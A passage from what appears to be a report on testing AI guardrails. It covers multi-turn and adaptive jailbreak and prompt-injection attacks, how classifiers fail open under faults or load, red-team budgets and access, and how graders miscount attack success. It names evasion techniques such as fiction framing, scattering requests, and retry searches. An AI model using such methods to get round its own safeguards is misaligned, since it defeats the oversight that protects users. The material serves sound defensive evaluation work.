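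Rewording a request without changing its meaning should not change the guardrail's decision. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular formulations from avoiding the underlying harm, and recommends reporting how consistent decisions are across rewordings. An overall block rate does not show this consistency. Suppose testers write 200 harmful requests in five wordings each, and the guardrail blocks 95% of the 1,000 prompts. The 50 misses might be ten requests that get through in every wording, which suggests a gap in the guardrail's coverage. Or they might be 50 different requests that each get through in one wording, in which case someone willing to rephrase could succeed with a quarter of the 200 requests.

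Testers should run each wording several times, because the same prompt can get different decisions. Jordan took the prompts that each model had refused, leaving out the harmful collections, and gave each prompt to that model four more times. Between 1.9% and 15.0% of the prompts, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals and answers. These figures are rough, because other reasonable ways of handling disagreements between the two AI judges would have put the 1.9% anywhere from 1.1% to 29.1%. A tester who tries each wording only once will still mistake some of this variation for an effect of the wording.

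### Long conversations

A harmful purpose can emerge gradually over a conversation. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives an example from Anthropic's November advice, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might seem harmless on its own. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes, then failing the whole conversation if any answer is inappropriate. Longer conversations offer more chances to fail, so testers have to fix the number of turns before comparing two systems.

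Single-prompt results can be a poor guide to what happens over several turns. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for the technology company Cisco. They used 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the answers. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
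|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, found multi-turn rates two to ten times as high as single-prompt rates, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The newer results are less uniform. All three Amazon models did better in the multi-turn test than in the single-prompt test, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models despite a weak single-prompt result. The setting that makes Grok reason before answering was associated with a multi-turn rate about half as high, so a report on Grok that did not mention the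 setting would be hard to use.

Part of the gap may come from giving the attacker more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that a multi-turn method can succeed more often because of better prompts, better decisions about when to change direction, or just a larger search budget. If each prompt to GPT-5.4 has a 2.74% chance of success, ten unrelated prompts have about a 24% chance of at least one success, almost exactly the model's multi-turn rate. This does not show that repetition explains the result, but a tester could check by giving both tests the same harmful goals and number of attempts.

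Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when customers worry about these figures. Conley and Chang say clearly, though, that they tested base models without the content filters a finished product might have, and that they selected some prompts for their effectiveness. The rates are not estimates of how often attacks succeed in real use. For a verification report, the developer would need to repeat the tests on the configuration it deploys to users.

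Long conversations can produce false positives too. A nurse who spends forty turns reviewing overdose cases will use many alarming words, and a classifier that reads the whole conversation may begin to block questions it would have allowed at the start. Testers should include long conversations about legitimate work that stays near a sensitive topic, and record the block rate at several points in them.

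### Heavy load and broken components

When one of its components stops working, a guardrail fails open if it lets requests through unchecked and fails closed if it blocks them. A developer might let a profanity filter fail open so that a homework service keeps running, but have a classifier for biological weapons fail closed. A third option is to send requests to a weaker model until the classifier recovers. The requirement should specify which of these the developer intends.

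To see what happens when the classifier fails, testers break it on purpose in a copy of the live system. They can switch it off, delay its reply past the time limit, or make it return an error or something the system cannot read. Each fault is worth testing because different code may handle it, and a programmer who planned for an error may have overlooked a missing reply. During each fault, the testers send harmless requests that the system normally answers and forbidden ones that the classifier normally blocks. The guardrail has failed open if the forbidden requests reach the model, and failed closed if even the harmless ones get no answer. If the classifier checks an answer while the model is still writing it, testers should also cause the fault halfway through, when the user may already have read the first part.

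The model's own refusals can hide an open failure. If the classifier is off and the model declines a forbidden request by itself, the tester may conclude that the classifier still works. Jordan avoided this confusion by using the technical data returned with each response, such as error codes, to identify which layer had acted. For Claude Opus 5, a classifier stopped 794 of the 7,664 prompts and the model itself refused another 790, so about half of the refusals came from the classifier. Haiku 4.5, from the same company, had no classifier blocks.

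Where such data is not available, testers can set the classifier to block a harmless phrase that the model would readily repeat. If the phrase appears in the output during the fault, the classifier has failed to block it. Knowing which layer acted also helps testers address over-refusal. On one collection of difficult but benign prompts, the classifier accounted for 73.7% of Opus 5's refusals, so retraining the model to be more permissive would have left most of them unchanged.

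Heavy load can cause the same failures without anything being broken. Testers can replay ordinary traffic at, for instance, twice the expected peak, mix in known forbidden requests, and record how many requests received a classifier decision before the time limit. If 0.1% of a million daily requests go unchecked and 100 of the million are harmful, about one harmful request would go unchecked every ten days. This assumes timeouts happen at random. If very long documents cause most of them, people who send long documents get much less protection than average, and an attacker could notice. Testers should also record whether anyone received an alert and whether normal checking resumed when the load fell.

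### Conditions nobody listed

These tests can confirm how a guardrail behaves under the conditions the testers described, but they provide no direct evidence about conditions the testers did not think of. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested models that operate a computer through windows and menus. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that the model did things in this setting that it rarely or never did in text conversations. The previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results in the same setting. The earlier text tests may have been accurate about text, but they could not have revealed this weakness.

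Testers can find some of the conditions they missed by comparing their list with the service's logs. For example, they might find that 3% of requests arrive as photographs of handwritten notes, although every test used typed text. They can then add photographs to the test set or state in the report that the results do not cover them.

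## Attacking the guardrail: who tests, with what access and for how long

Attackers look for conditions that testers did not list. To test a guardrail against such attackers, a developer needs a red team, whose skill and resources affect the result. "We found no jailbreak" could follow an afternoon's work by one engineer or two months' work by several hundred specialists, so the report has to describe the red team as carefully as it describes the product.

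### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Static tests need few resources, and a developer can rerun one after each update to check that old jailbreaks still fail. But the attacks in them were usually written to beat an earlier system. Adaptive tests, in which the attacker learns from each refusal, need more resources and are hard to repeat exactly, because a second team will have different ideas.

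The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their methods to each one. Some defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

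Three of the 12 defences add protective wording to the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO), and three retrain the model on examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign). Four are filters that look for suspicious text: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. For seven of these, the researchers used 80 prompt-injection tasks from a public benchmark, first with the benchmark's own fixed attack and then with an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts per task. These are the results when the defences protected Gemini 2.5 Pro:

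| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark, and the search raised it to 96%. On other tests, adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also evaded Data Sentinel every time, although the Data Sentinel paper had reported that it missed almost nothing. The tests differed too much to rank the defences by these figures.

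PIGuard did best in the table, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, so some of its apparent strength may come from blocking things it should have let through.

A static test can also hide a defence's benefits. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, so it could not show whether a defence helped. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the unprotected model, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Both defences therefore helped within the limit of 800 attempts, but Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would overcome them.

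*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. The study took the success rate of the most effective attack on each of seven defences and averaged those rates. On Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

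However, the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive figure from a "vulnerable subset" of 40, used because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have taken too many resources. If those 40 were easier to attack than the rest, some of the rise would have appeared with the static attacks too. Running the static attacks on the same 40 would show how much. The researchers were also arguing for a new defence of their own, which kept all six adaptive attacks below 10%. That is a good result, but Nasr and colleagues' experience suggests waiting until someone motivated to break the defence has tried before relying on it.

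A verification report needs to state whether the attackers could change their approach after a failure, and whether anyone designed an attack for this particular guardrail. Some teams run a general-purpose attack program with a small computing budget and call the test adaptive because the program reacts to the model's answers. Nasr and colleagues consider such tests too weak to support a claim of robustness.

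### People and programs

Programs can make thousands of attempts overnight, and they keep a complete record. People are slower and more expensive, but they sometimes notice a weakness that nobody told the program to look for. To compare the two, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with over 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. Human red-teamers succeeded in all 29 scenarios that were also tested by automated search, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Each scenario combined a task, a defence and a model.

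The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, so it compares several hundred people with a single run of a search program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The human advantage seems to come largely from the number of different people who tried. A developer might get some of the same benefit by restarting the search several times, since its results vary a lot from run to run.

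This comparison is also more than a year old. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite failed attacks, and models have improved so much since then that the gap may have narrowed or closed. An automated red team is limited by the model that drives it, so if a report mentions "automated red teaming" without naming the model, the date and the number of runs, a reader can't tell whether a newer model would find more.

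For human testers, the equivalent details are how many people took part and how experienced they were. Sign-up figures can overstate participation, because many people register for a competition and barely try. When Anthropic ran a bounty programme on an early version of its classifiers, it invited 405 people but counted as active only the 183 who had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

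### What the attackers know

Some testers see only the product's answers. Others also see the scores a classifier gives to each attempt, and a few have the model itself and can inspect its internal calculations. Each increase in access makes the attack easier. For instance, the MELON defence depends on a hidden check. Nasr and colleagues used a search to attack a version of the system built on Llama-3.3-70B. The search succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about the check, and 95% of the time when given a full description of the defence.

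Security engineers tell testers more than a criminal would know because secrets leak, and a guardrail that works only while its design stays secret can fail all at once. Informed testing also gives more useful evidence when the testers find no way through, because if skilled people who know how the guardrail works can't break it, people who know less will probably struggle too. When uninformed testers fail, the developer learns little about what an informed attacker could do. If informed testers succeed, the developer may still need to find out how likely an outsider is to discover the same method.

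Feedback is another form of access. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon from a chatbot's instructions can't easily tell whether the instructions are correct. Participants in Anthropic's public tests had an easier task than a real attacker because a grading system showed them which answers contained enough detail.

The report should also mention any protections the developer switched off for the test. Companies often exempt testers from account bans so they can keep working. This makes sense for a test of the classifier, but the results will understate how hard it is to attack the live service, where repeated blocks might lead to an investigation.

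### Time, attempts and money

Nearly every guardrail fails eventually, so the time it takes to break one is often the more useful measure. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in every leading system they examined, but that the time they needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A report that recorded only whether the testers succeeded would not have shown this improvement.

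The time also varied with the subject. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, presumably because developers had worked hardest on biology. The Institute found very little relation between how capable a model was on ordinary benchmarks and how well it resisted jailbreaks. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer, or that a guardrail that holds in one subject will hold in another.

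For the same reason, attack success rates need to be reported with the number of attacks allowed. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes tests of prompt injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time "within 15 attacks", and an Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. The two figures are comparable because they share the limit of 15, but the rate for Gemini might be higher after 150 attempts. In the tracker's tests, protections against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

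Without a limit on attempts, the same test can produce both a reassuring number and an alarming one. In the human competition run by Nasr and colleagues, only 0.4% of the submissions against one version of Gemini protected by MELON succeeded. But participants could submit as often as they liked, and an attacker may need only one success.

Hours of work are harder to count than attempts. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the hours spent on Anthropic's bounty from usage logs, then adjusted the estimate using participants' own reports. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They acknowledge that the self-reports may have inflated it, and the paper's headline figure is a more cautious "over 3,000". Even an accurate total doesn't show how the hours were divided among testers, which matters because one specialist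 with 1,000 hours may develop a new attack, while a thousand people with an hour each will mostly repeat well-known ones.

### Who the testers work for

A developer's own staff can start testing before release, read the code and get a weakness fixed the same day. But they tend to share the assumptions of the people who built the guardrail, and their employer wants to launch. Outside testers bring different ideas and have less reason to hope for a clean result, but they depend on the developer for access and often for payment.

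Agreements about publication matter as much as money. Rich Barton-Cooper, an independent researcher, and Adam Gleave, who leads the research nonprofit FAR.AI, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that non-disclosure agreements keep vulnerabilities from the public, and that developers have an incentive to play down what outsiders find. Someone who looks for jailbreaks without an agreement may be violating the company's usage policy, and the legal protections for people who report ordinary security flaws may not apply. Silence from independent researchers is therefore poor evidence that they found nothing.

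Gray Swan (2026) deals with the problem by separating its public tests from its private work for AI companies. It pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes models, although the prompt injection result for Nvidia's model doesn't suggest favouritism. A verification report can likewise name who paid for the testing, who chose the attacks and who could block publication of the results.

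Bounty programmes open testing to a larger group and pay for results. This is a cheap way to get variety, since most participants earn nothing. But participants aim for whatever earns the prize. In Anthropic's bounty, an answer counted once it contained half the detail that an unprotected model would give, so nobody had a financial reason to look for a more powerful attack. A bounty also attracts only people who find the prize worth their time. The report should state the prize, what earned it and how many people seriously tried, because a small prize going unclaimed is weak evidence that the guardrail works.

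### FAR.AI's leaderboard and Minimal Standard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of guardrails on leading models, along with a proposed minimum standard. The comparison is a good example of a large static test whose designers are open about its limits.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, collected mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, into complete attacks that could each carry any harmful request. A computer assembled 1,000 attacks at random. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500, choosing combinations that tend to work in practice but not tailoring them to any one model. Every model was tested with all 1,500 attacks.

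The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying every attack on all 360 requests would have been too expensive, so the researchers began with eight requests per domain and dropped any attack that failed on more than half of them. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, applied the same threshold, and then tested those that passed on the domain's full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set. The screening loses few universal jailbreaks, because an attack that works on 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing the first round.

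| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, so someone who read only the random results would have known where the models were weak but would have badly underestimated how easily a skilled person could jailbreak them.

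The $58 for Grok is the average spending per jailbreak found. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who wants just one reliable jailbreak, screens candidates cheaply and stops at the first success. That attacker would pay between $102 and $206 to jailbreak Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 to jailbreak Gemini. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay several times as much. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

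Biology was an exception. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, and the expert-guided attacks found none on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's public announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), obscures this result by describing a $58 attack that pulled harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". Some individual biology requests may have succeeded, but Grok's biology guardrail held by the study's own definition.

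FAR.AI calls its Minimal Standard a floor because it requires only that a model resist widely known attacks for which other companies already have working defences. Under the standard, no readily discoverable combination of these techniques should reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Failing is strong evidence that a guardrail is weak, since the attacks are easy to find and the remedies are public. A pass is much less conclusive because attackers can use methods the standard doesn't cover.

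The biggest omission is adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because repeated searches against a live model would have cost too much at this scale. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models. That is a serious gap for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted the static attacks, because static attacks are least informative about such models. The tests also took place in ordinary chat, without the tools an AI agent might use.

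"None found" also refers only to universal jailbreaks, so an attack that worked on a third of the requests in a domain would not have counted. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), overstates the result by saying that the two models "did not fail once". FAR.AI's own announcement more carefully describes the result as "not a certificate of safety".

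The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit on what this kind of search would cost if a universal jailbreak exists, not the price of breaking these two models. It comes from the amount of testing that FAR.AI did without success, so it would rise if FAR.AI ran more attacks and still found nothing, even with the same guardrails. The same figure appears for biology on Grok and Gemini.

The two developers whose models withstood the attacks had worked with FAR.AI before. In 2025 its researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the guardrails of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) describes how they helped OpenAI and Anthropic address them. This is how outside testing ought to work, and it may partly explain why the newer models did well. But a team with an unfamiliar style of attack would provide more independent evidence than another round of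 testing by FAR.AI.

### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

Anthropic's first large public tests show that a guardrail can withstand one group of testers and still fail when more people try. In 2024 and early 2025 the company was developing Constitutional Classifiers, which learn what to block from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It gave outsiders two months to try to break a prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that made the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was built and let them retry after learning which answers had passed.

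The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak. But Sharma and colleagues disclose that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's consumer site. No company could have sold a product that refused so much, so the result applied to a guardrail that would never be used in that form.

One reported attack did seem to succeed, because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers did not count this as a failure of the classifier, which is reasonable if they were testing only the classifier. A verification report about a whole deployment configuration should count it as a failure, because an attacker gets the same text either way.

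Anthropic then reworked the system to refuse far fewer harmless requests and put it online for anyone to attack from 3 to 10 February 2025. This test had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours in total. For five days nobody got the system to answer all eight questions. Four participants did so in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

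The demonstration involved roughly as many hours as the bounty, so comparing the two doesn't show that the bounty was too short. The demonstration also had nearly twice as many active people, a less restrictive guardrail, different questions and faster feedback, and any of these could explain the result. The timing within the demonstration is better evidence that duration matters, because Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout. If the company had planned a five-day test, it would have reported that nobody passed. But Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, so extra motivation may have helped as well as extra time.

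*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further testing of Anthropic's older design, which checked questions and answers separately. Attackers could get past it by scattering a harmful request through harmless material or by disguising the answer. The researchers therefore replaced it with a classifier that reads questions and answers together, and then developed versions that need less computation. Paid red-teamers attacked each version with eight target questions. The researchers classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got substantial answers to more than five of them.

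| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty's 569,000 attempts had missed these jailbreaks, so a report that relied on the bounty alone would have described its result accurately but wrongly implied that the guardrail had no universal jailbreaks.

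The version for everyday use withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, and Anthropic stated in its summary that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. It also had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. However, it faced only 198,000 attempts, far fewer than the version at the top of the table. If it were no better than that version, testers would find about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average in that many attempts, and none about a third of the time. This rough calculation assumes that the attempts were equally skilled in both programmes and that each success was independent of the others. The new version may well be stronger, but showing that on this measure would take several hundred thousand more attempts, preferably including some by the kind of experts who broke its predecessor.

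## Deciding what counts as a failure

After an attack test, someone has to decide which answers are failures. That means defining a harmful answer, choosing who or what applies the definition, and deciding how to count partial answers and repeated tries. Two teams that make these choices differently can report very different attack success rates from the same transcripts.

### From a transcript to a score

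Early jailbreak researchers often searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none. This check is easy to run and exactly repeatable, but a model can omit those phrases and still provide nothing useful. Most teams now use a grader, either a person or an AI model, who reads the request and the answer and applies a written rule.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. The graders use quite different rules. JailbreakRadar can count an answer as a successful jailbreak if the model merely expresses willingness to help, provided the answer is relevant and adds something of substance. StrongReject gives refusals zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions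 and marks each separately. It agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. The JADES team also built the first set, so JADES's lead on the second is better evidence.

A grader can agree with human labels on most answers and still make many mistakes. The JailbreakBench grader matched the human labels on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 of the 330 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 real successes. Because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, the grader's success rate of about 26% was close to the human figure of 22%. The errors might not cancel out with a different mix of answers.

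A more specific rule leaves less to the grader's judgement. *Fortress*, a benchmark from the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, has a separate scoring guide for each of its more than 1,000 adversarial requests. A panel of AI models applies these guides.

### Partial and useless answers

Many answers fall between a refusal and full compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of AI graders, used a five-point scale: explicit refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. The researchers counted the last three as harmful. Anthropic's bounty programme set its cut-off at half the detail an unprotected model would give.

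How testers classify these middle cases can affect the result more than the attacks themselves. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) sorted 900 answers to jailbreak prompts into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The reference grader, an AI model, labelled 16.9% of the answers as compliance and 52.0% as something other than refusal. A developer could publish either number as the attack success rate. Testers also have to decide what separates an evasion from a refusal. Some answers explained how to protect card data when the prompt had asked how to steal it. Bin Safi counted such replies as evasions, which raised another grader's non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points.

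Other answers comply with a forbidden request but are useless, such as malicious code that doesn't run. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted such answers as harmful because it judged whether the model complied, not whether the result worked. That makes sense if the requirement concerns the model's behaviour, since a model that complies may give a working answer next time. The grader has to know whether the answer would work if the requirement concerns real-world harm.

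Sometimes only a specialist can tell whether an answer counts as a failure. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as ordinary users and got past the guardrails of four chatbots. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that two of the chatbots produced bomb plans, and that a bomb squad commander confirmed the devices would detonate. Few testers can have an expert check every answer. They can have an ordinary grader record whether the model complied, then ask an expert whether the most serious answers would work, and report the two results separately.

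### When two success rates can be compared

People often compare attack success rates to decide which model is safer or whether a new guardrail has helped. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many such comparisons don't support the conclusions drawn from them. The paper treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, the tester has to specify what counts as a successful attack, which harmful requests are of interest, and what knowledge and resources the attackers have.

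They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, requires that each reported rate accurately measure the probability it is supposed to estimate.

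Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 study of the model Llama 2 13B Chat. The study reported an 89% success rate for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. It reported 31% for an older attack, GCG, which adds computer-generated text to the prompt. But the researchers collected only one answer per request for GCG, compared with 392 for their own attack, eight from each of 49 settings. A scoring program then picked the most promising of the 392 for the final judgement.

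The 89% estimates how often at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single answer does. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but a fair test would give both attacks the same number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also checked how much an attacker could gain just by retrying. They took 160 plain requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, without a jailbreak, using a setting that makes the answers more random. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% for a single try on this model, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries. The two teams used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should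 have to beat simple repetition before anyone calls it effective.

Measurement validity can fail because the requests are not harmful. The same 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political category. They judged seven others borderline and two harmless. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this problem by collecting weapons and malicious-code requests that are useful only for causing harm. Such requests are much easier to score, but they leave out the dual-use cases on which guardrails make many of their mistakes.

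Using the same grader for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the grader may make different errors on each. Suppose two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the grader classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so it reports that 46% of the answers are harmful. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60% and makes the second model look worse.

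The choice of grader can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an AI grader gave 64% and 36%.

None of this affects a red team that only wants to show that a bypass exists. It needs just one confirmed example and doesn't have to calculate a rate.

### When the grader flags harmless answers

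Like a classifier's false positives, a grader's false flags matter most when harm is rare. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's answers are harmful, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. The expected measured rate is:

(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.999) = 0.01094, or about 1.1%

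In a test with 100,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, the grader would flag 95 of the harmful answers and 999 of the harmless ones. The reported harm rate would be about eleven times the true rate, and 91% of the flagged answers would be harmless.

A tester who knows the grader's error rates can estimate the true rate by subtracting the false-flag rate from the measured rate and dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-flag rate. Here, that gives (0.01094 − 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.01), or 0.1%. But a small error in the assumed false-flag rate can change the result substantially. If the tester believed it was 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would double to about 0.2%, and at 1.1% it would fall slightly below zero. It is safer to have people reread all 1,094 flagged answers, about 1% of the total. That removes the false alarms, though it can't recover the five harmful answers that the grader missed.

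Graders may also do worse on jailbroken answers than on the examples their developers used to validate them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four AI graders with 6,642 human labels. On a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, the graders were right only slightly more than half the time. Another AI grader had already flagged every answer in the collection, so the easy refusals were missing. The result therefore shows that these graders, some built on quite old models, were poor at separating real successes from doubtful ones. The title overstates the problem, because the result does not show that the graders misjudge half of all answers.

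Asking several graders to vote did not solve the problem. On several kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously but were wrong, presumably because they had the same weaknesses.

Retries make false flags more damaging. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who collects 100 harmless answers to one request has about a 63% chance that at least one will be counted as a success. The audit included an attack called Best-of-N, which tries slightly altered versions of a prompt, up to 10,000 times per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

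### When the grader misses harmful answers

An insensitive grader produces the opposite error, which a developer is less likely to notice because the result looks like good news. Bin Safi gave eight AI graders the same rule and the same 900 answers from the model Gemma 3 12B. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, labelled none of the answers as compliant, while the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 128 and Claude Opus 5 found 179. A developer who used only the Llama grader would have reported a clean result for a model that complied with more than a hundred harmful requests.

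The usual check, agreement with a reference grader, would not have caught this. Llama agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of the answers, but the reference grader had labelled 71.6% of them as refusals, so a program that printed "refusal" every time would have scored nearly as well.

Llama labelled 96 of the 128 compliant answers as evasions and the other 32 as refusals. Many of the attacks presented the request as fiction or history, and the scoring rule mentioned fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion. Bin Safi suggests that the small graders reacted to the style and missed the harmful content, but has not tested this directly.

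The reference grader may have missed some harm too. Human labels on a sample of the Gemma answers implied a compliance rate of 28.2%, compared with 14.9% for the reference grader on the same sample. These figures are rough because the sample had only 89 usable answers.

Testers can look for this failure without human labels by counting how many answers the grader put in each category. If it recorded about 180 evasions and no compliance, testers would have good reason to read the evasions. Testers can also mix in answers that experts have confirmed as harmful, and if the grader misses those, its grades cannot support a clean result.

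### One attempt or many

Even with a perfect grader, testers still have to decide how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of getting past a model's chemical-weapons safeguards in one attempt. In November 2026 this was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of success in one.

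| Independent attempts | Gemini 4 Neon | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 1.4% |
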